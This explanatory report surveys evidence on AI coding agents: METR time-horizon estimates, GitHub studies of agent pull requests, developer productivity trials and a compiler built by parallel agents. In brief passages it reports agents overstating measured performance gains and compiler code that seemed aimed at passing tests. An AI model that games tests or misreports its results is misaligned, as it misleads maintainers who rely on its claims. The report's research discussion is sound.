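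| Task length | Passes the tests | Accepted, if 70% of passing work is acceptable | Accepted, if 50% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 68% | 49% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 54% | 38% |
| 21 minutes | 71% | 50% | 36% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 16% | 12% |

If reviewers would accept only half of the passing work, the agent would have to pass every time to reach 50% acceptance. The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so no task is short enough and there is no 50% horizon. If reviewers would accept a share *a* of the passing work, the odds of passing must rise from 1 to 1 / (2*a* − 1). The horizon shrinks by a factor of 1.3 when *a* is 90%, 1.8 when it is 80%, and 6.4 when it is 60%.

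The real effect can be larger. In METR's second review of agent patches, the maintainers' verdicts shortened the models' horizons on SWE-bench Verified by a factor of about 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. These drops may be so large partly because difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. For the models, difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily at other lengths. Where difficulty hardly changes with length, a slightly stricter standard can shorten the horizon a lot. SWE-bench Verified contains different tasks, so this is only a possible explanation.

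The constant share is the more important assumption for predicting progress. If *a* stays at 70%, the stricter horizon is always 2.9 times shorter than the ordinary one, and the two grow at the same rate. But longer tasks have more requirements to miss, so *a* may well fall with length. For example, if *a* is 90% for one-minute tasks and loses a twentieth of its value with every doubling of task length, it falls to 50% at about 47 hours. Better test results alone could never push the stricter horizon past that point, so the agent's passing work would have to improve as well.

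### Measurements beyond 16 hours

During 2026, the best models outgrew METR's task suite. METR had enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of those take people 16 hours or longer. The published intervals show the effect:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
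| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

When METR added the third of these results in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

Estimates near the limit also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) found in March that correcting a modelling mistake shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly changed those of earlier ones. Human times are also uncertain, and Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR more often has to guess them for long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted to LessWrong, that taking people's failed attempts into account would lengthen the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic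 error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors on how people misread the results. According to the note, a company can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The suite is far too small to measure horizons at that level. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. The measure may not suit every kind of task. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price,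 which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's success rate.

METR published results from a new suite on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, horizons would reach a month of full-time work (167 hours) seven to eight months later. The 2025 paper's central estimate for that milestone was mid-2029.

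The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is a coding assignment, but designing an evaluation requires much the same ability to recognise useful work as designing a feature from a vague request.

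Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't show whether improvement on messier tasks has sped up.

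### Whether messier work follows with a delay

If agents have a shorter horizon on messy work but the same doubling time, they reach each horizon length later on that work. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. A difference in growth rate would matter much more. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, starting from o1, reaching a one-month horizon would take 4.8 years at the growth rate they then used. Halving every horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

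Several findings favour a constant delay. Agents improved as fast on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the cleaner half. METR has also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, even where the horizons themselves were very different. For example, horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Joel Becker uses the same logic when he argues that even a tenfold gap between test results and maintainers' verdicts would soon close.

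Recent forecasts based on the trend have also been too cautious, at least for well-specified tasks. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, it was already about 12 hours. In November, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of AI research.

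Progress on automatically scored tasks might not carry over to messier work, plausibly because of how companies train their models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. If a program can score a task, a company can train on it, or on thousands like it. METR's January note therefore acknowledges that it is hard to build automatically scored tasks that do not overestimate performance on real work. It is much harder to score whether a design will still make sense in two years, so models may improve more slowly at judging that.

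*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that data from inside AI companies already show such a difference. OpenAI and Google have published figures on their models' performance on their own employees' work. Naam compared these with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

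Differences in measurement could account for much of that gap. If OpenAI measured tasks by the time its own employees would need, the difference between maintainers and contractors in METR's comparison could by itself explain a factor of 5 to 18. Real workloads also include tasks that an agent can't complete at all, for instance because it lacks access to a system. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison, and an 80% horizon is especially sensitive to them. With a *β* of 0.6, it becomes 2.2 times shorter if 10% of tasks are impossible, becomes 5 times shorter if 15% are, and falls to zero if 20% are.

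These explanations account less well for Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark-based estimates. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by the same factor each month, so its growth rate would not change. Employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The data cover only four months at one company and are not conclusive, but they are the most direct evidence so far that the growth rates differ.

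Other tests of real work confirm that a gap exists. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A single round of tests can't show how fast models are approaching that standard.

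The practical difference between the two views grows quickly. Suppose horizons on well-specified tasks double every 3.6 months and are now ten times as long as those for messier work. If both double at that rate, horizons for messier work stay a year behind. If horizons for messier work instead double every 7.2 months, they become ten times as long in two years, but the gap grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

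## Studies of agent pull requests in public repositories

GitHub's public records show what projects did with agents' changes in ordinary use, outside the artificial settings of benchmarks, experiments and studies with recruited reviewers. In most comparisons, projects merged agents' pull requests less often than people's. Agents changed tests at least as often as people did, although few of their speed improvements came with a speed test. Agents' merged changes needed somewhat more bug fixes than people's, but about 96% of the agents' changes had no identified fix in the first month after merging.

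### How researchers identify agents' work

Most of these studies start from AIDev, a dataset that researchers at Queen's University in Canada built by searching GitHub for traces that coding agents leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) describes the search rule for each agent. The counts below come from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) and cover the part of AIDev that most researchers use.

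| Agent | Trace that identifies a pull request | Search starts | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Branch name beginning `codex/` | 16 May 2025 | 21,799 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name beginning `copilot/`, plus the Copilot login | 1 January 2025 | 4,970 |
| Devin | Devin's own account as author | 24 December 2024 | 4,827 |
| Cursor | Branch name beginning `cursor/` | 1 January 2025 | 1,541 |
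| Claude Code | The line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 24 February 2025 | 459 |

These 33,596 pull requests come from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects as bookmarks. The full *AIDev* dataset (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 pull requests up to 1 August 2025, but it includes reviews, comments and code edits only for the smaller set. Codex accounts for 65% of the smaller set, even though it launched eleven weeks before the cutoff, so an average across all agents mostly reflects Codex.

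Li and colleagues' first paper uses 6,628 pull requests as a human comparison group. All were created in 2025 in projects with at least 500 stars, and none showed traces of an agent. A later version of AIDev runs to November 2025 and adds Google's agent Jules, but it has no human group, so researchers who study newer work have to collect their own human pull requests.

### Merge rates

In their first paper, Li and colleagues found that projects had merged 76.8% of human pull requests and between 38.2% and 65.3% of agent pull requests, depending on the agent. Some of the unmerged pull requests were still open, so the table below also gives the merged share of closed pull requests. The last column uses counts from *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a study of AIDev's larger set of projects.

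| Author | Merged, projects with 500+ stars | Merged share of closed, same projects | Merged, projects with 100+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77% | 83% | 76% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65% | 75% | 83% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 59% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 65% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38% | 54% | 43% |

Codex trails people by about 12 points in the first column but is ahead of them in the last. The larger set adds thousands of Codex pull requests from less popular projects but almost no human ones, because AIDev's human sample covers only projects with at least 500 stars. The 83% and the 76% therefore come from different groups of projects.

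Merge rates also depend on how each agent opens pull requests. Copilot opens its pull request before finishing the work, so a failed attempt remains as an unmerged pull request. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open theirs through the account of the developer who launched them. That developer may have already checked the work and may have the authority to merge it. Among merged pull requests, the median time to merge was 18 minutes for Codex, 3.9 hours for people and 17.2 hours for Copilot. Merge rate is therefore a poor way to compare the quality of the agents' code.

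The gap in merge rates between agents and people persists in some better-controlled comparisons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same developers had written themselves for the same projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 agent pull requests meant to improve performance with 1,130 human ones from the same weeks, up to June 2026. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agent pull requests and 73.3% of the human ones. Changes over time varied by agent. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin were higher in the fourth quarter than in the first, but Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the fourth.

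### Reasons for rejection

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 1,497 of the 3,225 bug fixes (46%) proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. Many rejections happen for reasons other than the quality of the code, such as reviewers losing interest or someone else fixing the same issue first. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an analysis that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests.

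The most detailed evidence comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,262 agent fixes for slow or wasteful code in 582 projects. Projects had merged 57% of the fixes that were no longer open, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The acceptance rate rose with the agent's track record in the project, from roughly a third to 70%. It also ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged other agent pull requests. Qi and colleagues detected no comparable effect from the fix's content, description, tests or measurements.

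One possible explanation is that maintainers judge who submitted a change more than the change itself. Another is that projects that merge many agent changes have developers who choose suitable tasks and write good instructions. The rejections weren't obviously mistaken. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes that had claimed a measured improvement, they confirmed the improvement in only 6. This was a small pilot with three runs per fix, and agents had built most of the test workloads.

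### How much review agents' changes receive

Most pull requests by both agents and people have no recorded review. In the popular projects covered by the first AIDev paper, 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's had no review from a person or a bot. In the larger set, 24.2% of agents' pull requests received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. Developers can read a patch without leaving a review or comment, so these figures understate how often patches were read. Even so, a merge on GitHub often involves much less scrutiny than METR's maintainers applied.

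Kraishan compared agents on the pull requests that had review records. Copilot's pull requests drew the most attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 formal requests for changes each. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents. They were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which functional correctness, rather than style, was the most common theme in comments on agents' pull requests.

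### Whether agents write tests

The largest comparison of tests, *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 had traces of agents. Across all projects, about 60% of pull requests changed test code, whether or not they had such traces. But among pull requests of the same size in the same project, those with traces of agents had 1.65 times the odds of changing tests, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

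Pooling projects can hide such a difference. In an invented example, agents change tests in 90% of their pull requests in project A, and people do so in 80% of theirs. In project B, the rates are 50% for agents and 40% for people. If a quarter of the agents' pull requests and half of the people's are in project A, and the rest are in project B, the pooled rate is 60% for both groups, even though agents are 10 points ahead in each project.

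When agents change tests, they mostly add new ones. Their odds of adding a test were at least 1.5 times those of people, but their odds of modifying or deleting an existing one were 0.51 to 0.77 times those of people. Maintaining old tests may be harder for them because it requires knowing what each test was for. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three agents could repair failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed without checking the changed behaviour. Such tests produce no error message to prompt a repair.

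The agents' new tests contained an explicit check more often than people's tests did. In the 95 projects that Milanese and colleagues could build and run, they detected no difference in how much of the changed code the project's tests executed. But in pull requests that contained only tests, agents' tests executed 11 percentage points less of the code they exercised, although this result comes from only 11 projects. These coverage figures don't show whether the tests would fail if the code they executed were wrong.

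The median project here has three stars and three contributors, so these projects are less popular than those in AIDev. The data are fairly recent, with 40% of the agents' pull requests merged in March or April 2026. Together with Goel and colleagues' benchmark results, they suggest that missing tests, a fault METR found in 2025, have become less common.

### Whether the tests check the claim

A pull request can contain tests that have little to do with its stated purpose. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure how well the evidence in a pull request matches the change. Their tool checks, for example, whether new program logic comes with a test of that logic, and a changed interface with a test of the connected parts. They applied it to 1,454 agent pull requests, each paired with a human one of similar date and size from the same project.

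Dautovi and Wu had predicted that agents would leave more changes without matching evidence. Agents instead scored better on all four of the tool's questions, by 3 to 13 percentage points. But the tool's verdicts agreed with human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the question, below the 80% the researchers had required. The two human raters also agreed only weakly with each other. On the one question decided by a fixed rule, the difference could have been zero after Dautovi and Wu adjusted for size, linked issues and included tests. The judge model may have scored agents higher partly because their pull requests were well presented, so the result is weak evidence for or against the prediction.

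Performance fixes allow a clearer check, because anyone can run the code and time it. Agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. An ordinary test can show that the changed code still gives the right answer, but not that it is faster.

A fix for the scheduling program Cal.com did include such a test. Devin rewrote a function that finds free time slots and reported that this cut its running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The test fails if the function takes more than two seconds on a large calendar. One maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second, another approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened it. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. If Devin's figures are right, the test would fail on the old code, as a good regression test should. But even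 with the lower limit, the new code could become 14 times slower and still pass.

Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 merged performance fixes that had changed a test. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. The sample is small, so the true share that deliver the claimed improvement could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Still, all 30 had passed whatever review their projects gave them, so merged performance work by agents is evidently often not production-complete.

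People also leave performance claims unsupported. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, 82.3% of agents' pull requests and 80.6% of people's reported some evidence that the change worked, but only about half of those in each group gave a performance figure. Agents relied more than people on arguments from reading the code and less on benchmarks (46.1% versus 57.2%). That difference had disappeared by mid-2026. Peng and colleagues did not re-run the code, and nobody has repeated Qi and colleagues' experiment on human fixes, so it is unclear whether people's claims are correct more often than agents'.

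### Documentation

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), which covers 33,097 pull requests in AIDev, found that when agents changed code, they also changed documentation in 37.0% of cases. This is not a completeness rate, because many code changes need no documentation and the study has no human comparison. Some of the documentation is meant for other agents. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` are among the files that agents edited most, and the three most common instruction files account for up to a tenth of the pull requests that changed documentation.

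Projects readily accepted documentation written by agents. The first AIDev paper reports that they merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation pull requests and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of people's. Projects also merged 81.1% of closed agent pull requests that touched documentation, compared with 75.0% of those that changed only code, but the documentation group includes pull requests that changed nothing else, which carry little risk.

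### Bug fixes after merging

To find out how often a merged change needed repair, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues collected 6,774 agent merges and 5,044 human ones from popular AIDev projects. They identified repairs in two steps:

1. They listed every later pull request that the same project merged within 30 days, that AIDev labelled as a fix and that edited at least one of the same files. Lockfiles, changelogs and similar files did not count.
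2. A judge model decided whether each of these candidates corrected the earlier change or merely touched the same file. When a person checked 60 of the fixes it had confirmed, 54 were right.

Of the agent merges with a full 30 days of records, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had one confirmed in the second step.

The comparison between agent and human merges uses a shorter period, 30 days, for which both groups have data. In that time, 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human merges had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

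Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The measured fix rate for human merges was 2.34%, so their odds were 0.0234 / 0.9766, or 0.02396. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.62 gives odds of 0.0388 for agents, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0388 / 1.0388, or about 3.7%. That is about 14 more fixes per 1,000 merges than for humans. Both rates are probably too low, because the method misses slower repairs and those made in other files.

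The result also covers a narrow range of agents. Every merge needed 30 days of follow-up records by 28 June 2025, so all of them date from before the end of May. Cursor had only four merges, none of Copilot's had a confirmed fix, and Claude Code had very few merges in the data. The 74 agent merges that needed fixing must therefore come almost entirely from Devin and the first two weeks of Codex.

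Across the longer period, the same agent that wrote the original change wrote 69.6% of the confirmed fixes, while people wrote 27.4%. "Same agent" means the same product, often launched by a developer who had noticed the fault. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial start-up, found a similar limit in data on approvals and merges: the logs recorded that an agent had issued a command, but not who had decided on it. The 69.6% figure therefore does not measure how much time people spent finding the faults.

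Few things visible when a pull request was merged predicted whether it would later need a fix. The clearest predictor was its number of commits, or saved sets of edits. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, presumably because changes that took many rounds of work were harder to get right.

### How long agents' code lasts

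In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. For each line later changed or deleted, they identified the commit responsible and its purpose. Overall, agents' lines were not replaced at a clearly different rate from people's (1.11 times the rate, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45). But bug-fixing commits replaced agents' lines at 1.51 times the rate for people's lines (1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, such commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

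Kraishan's results are more favourable to agents. Projects reverted (undid) 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's. Devin's rate, 14.5%, was higher than people's, and the rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from people's. Kraishan also measured churn, the number of later commits per 100 changed lines, and found that Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had less of it than people.

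| | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Xia and Miller | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit followed | Pull request | Line of code | Most-changed file in each pull request |
| Outcome | Confirmed bug fix within 30 days | Replacement by a bug-fixing commit | Revert within 90 days |
| Source of agents' work | Same projects as people's | Same projects as people's | Many projects without human data |
| Agents compared with people | 1.62 times the odds | 1.51 times the rate | Codex 0.50 and Devin 1.31 times the odds, others similar |

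Some of the findings that seem to disagree are compatible. Projects revert a change when it does more harm than good, and they fix a bug when the rest of the change is worth keeping. An agent's changes could therefore be reverted less often but need more bug fixes, if they had fewer serious faults and more small ones. Xia and Miller's two results are also compatible, because bug fixes are only part of all later changes, and agents' lines were replaced less often for formatting and releases.

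Differences between projects may skew Kraishan's comparison of revert rates for Codex and humans. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, which also contain 9,750 pull requests from all the agents combined. The revert rate for Codex alone covers 17,756 merges, so at least 45% of them come from projects with no human pull requests in the sample. If those projects revert changes less often, Codex would look better than it is. Kraishan detected reverts by searching for commits with revert-style messages that touched the same file. As described, this method would also count reverts of other people's changes to a frequently edited file.

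Kraishan's churn measure has a different problem, because it divides the number of later commits by the size of the pull request. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but its median pull request was more than nine times as large. Multiplying the median rate by the median size suggests roughly two or three later commits per pull request for both, so most of Claude Code's apparent advantage comes from its larger pull requests.

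The way researchers identify agents may matter even more. Xia and Miller look for an agent's name in the author details and signature of each commit. Codex was the agent that did best in Kraishan's study, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its commits in the AIDev data carried any such mark. Xia and Miller's human group therefore probably includes much of Codex's work, at least from 2025. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that several such choices, including whether researchers compare code across projects or only within them, can determine a study's conclusion.

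Results on security differ for similar reasons. Kraishan searched the added code for eight kinds of risky pattern, such as a password written directly into a program. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, an odds ratio of 0.63. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but that rate reflects only about 23 pull requests, which were large. Xia and Miller used an established security scanner and found 1.14 times as many warnings per changed line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many serious warnings. Both results can hold if the warnings in agents' code are concentrated in fewer places. Neither method confirms that an attacker could exploit the code.

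Project conditions also seem to matter. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a project's pull requests merged without review, the replacement rate of agents' lines relative to people's was about 6% higher. The statistical evidence is borderline, and the full set of project characteristics explained only 6% of the variation. They also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. This fits the controlled experiments in which agents inherited faulty code, but agents' share of the code and the odds of a correction might both rise for other reasons in a fast-growing project.

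### Selection, hidden agent code and age of the data

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. Developers decide which tasks to give an agent, and the mix differs from their own work. In the first AIDev paper, 21.3% of Codex's pull requests concerned documentation, compared with 7.8% of people's, and 42.2% of Copilot's were bug fixes, compared with 26.9% of people's. If developers keep the hardest or vaguest tasks for themselves, agents' merged work will look better than it would if agents were given the same tasks as people. Comparing within projects doesn't solve this, because developers choose which tasks to give agents within each project.

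Figures from after the merge also leave out the pull requests that projects rejected, which for some agents were about half of those submitted. Excluding Codex, whose commits can't be identified, only 54.1% of the agents' merged pull requests in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data consisted entirely of commits marked as the agent's. People may have repaired many of the others before merging. The extra bug fixes were therefore needed even after rejection and human revision had removed some of the faults, and an unreviewed agent's code would probably need more.

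Counting unlabelled agent code as human tends to shrink the measured difference between the two groups, whichever has the higher rate. For example, if 10% of human changes and 15% of agent changes need a fix, and a fifth of the "human" group is really agents' work, that group's rate would be 11% and the measured gap would shrink from 5 percentage points to 4. Engineers at the start-up described in *Who Approved This?* used agents without leaving a marker, so the researchers did not classify unmarked pull requests as human. Peng and colleagues found signs of AI use or automation in 3,447 (12%) of the 28,127 performance pull requests they had first classified as human.

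The main obstacle to applying these results to current agents is the age of the data. Kraishan's data end in July 2025, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison of agents with people ends earlier. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 but combine agents from a whole year in one estimate. Some habits changed over that time. In Peng and colleagues' data, the share of performance pull requests that reported evidence rose from about 70% to more than 90%, for agents and people alike. No comparable series shows whether the rate of bug fixes after merging has also changed.

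## Trials and case reports from working developers

Repository records can't show how long a task would have taken without an agent, because developers choose which tasks to hand over. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning tasks at random. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Its follow-up with later tools suggests that AI now saves time, but METR considers its estimate of the effect's size unreliable because developers kept so many tasks out of the study. Evidence on the newest models comes mostly from individual projects. Agents have written a compiler, a browser and a new version of a widely used programming tool, each in two weeks or less. Only the last had an existing product's full test suite to check it against, and it is the only one that went into general use.

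### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions. Each developer listed real tasks, normally taking up to two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can raise other measures of output, such as lines of code, even when no more work gets done.

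When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported the time they worked before and after another developer reviewed the change, so the trial measured the time to finish it, including revisions.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. This mistaken belief helps explain why they kept using the tools when they were free to stop.

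In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time checking and repairing AI output. That is roughly 11 of the 119 minutes, or more than half of the extra time, although AI also replaced some of their own writing and reading. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of generated code, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding everything and starting again by hand. None of the agent patches that METR reviewed the same year was ready to merge, which points to the same need for repair.

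Some developers did save time. One who had never used Git hooks, which run commands automatically when a developer saves a change, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another learned through Cursor that the project already had a helper function for a certain kind of test. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers knew well, so the result may not apply to people working on unfamiliar code or new projects.

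The confidence interval for the increase in completion time runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is better evidence that AI wasn't saving these developers much time than of how much it slowed them down. A participant pointed out another problem soon afterwards in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a post on LessWrong. The participant had not submitted some important or open-ended tasks, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The participant also warned that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

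### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. In the table, a negative number means tasks took less time when AI was allowed.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
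|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone don't establish a speedup. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

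One developer admitted to avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving such issues out of a trial can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no effect. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. However, this 36-hour difference overstates the saving if the developer would never have done the two long tasks by hand.

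Recording time was also harder than in 2025, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and it was unclear how many hours to count. Some also reported that AI changed the finished work, including the code quality, the number of tests and the amount of documentation. For those tasks, the times with and without AI were no longer for the same product.

METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, among other designs, and in the meantime has asked people to estimate how much AI helps them. In its May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median response for the value of their work was that AI made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. These estimates may be too high, because developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). If the survey's respondents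 did the same, their true speedup would be about twofold, but the size of the error may have changed. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how, in early 2026, sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked in parallel for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

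Carlini wrote none of the compiler by hand, and spent most of the human effort on tests and other feedback for the agents. The Linux kernel was a particular problem because all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler:

1. A program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
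2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the program switched more of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause.

Different agents could then work on different files. This method requires a working compiler for the same language, which a team building something truly new would not have.

The resulting compiler was impressive but incomplete. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its own tools for the final steps of building a program were still faulty, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke existing features. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this, but could not get the agents to remove several of the remaining limitations.

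In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner, who built the widely used compiler Clang, compared the compiler's code to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner found the overall design sound and well documented, but some choices seemed aimed at passing tests, and Lattner doubted that the compiler would work well beyond them. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) supports that doubt, finding that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that define the same function twice. Tests made only of valid programs can't expose that fault, but a free collection of tests for it is available.

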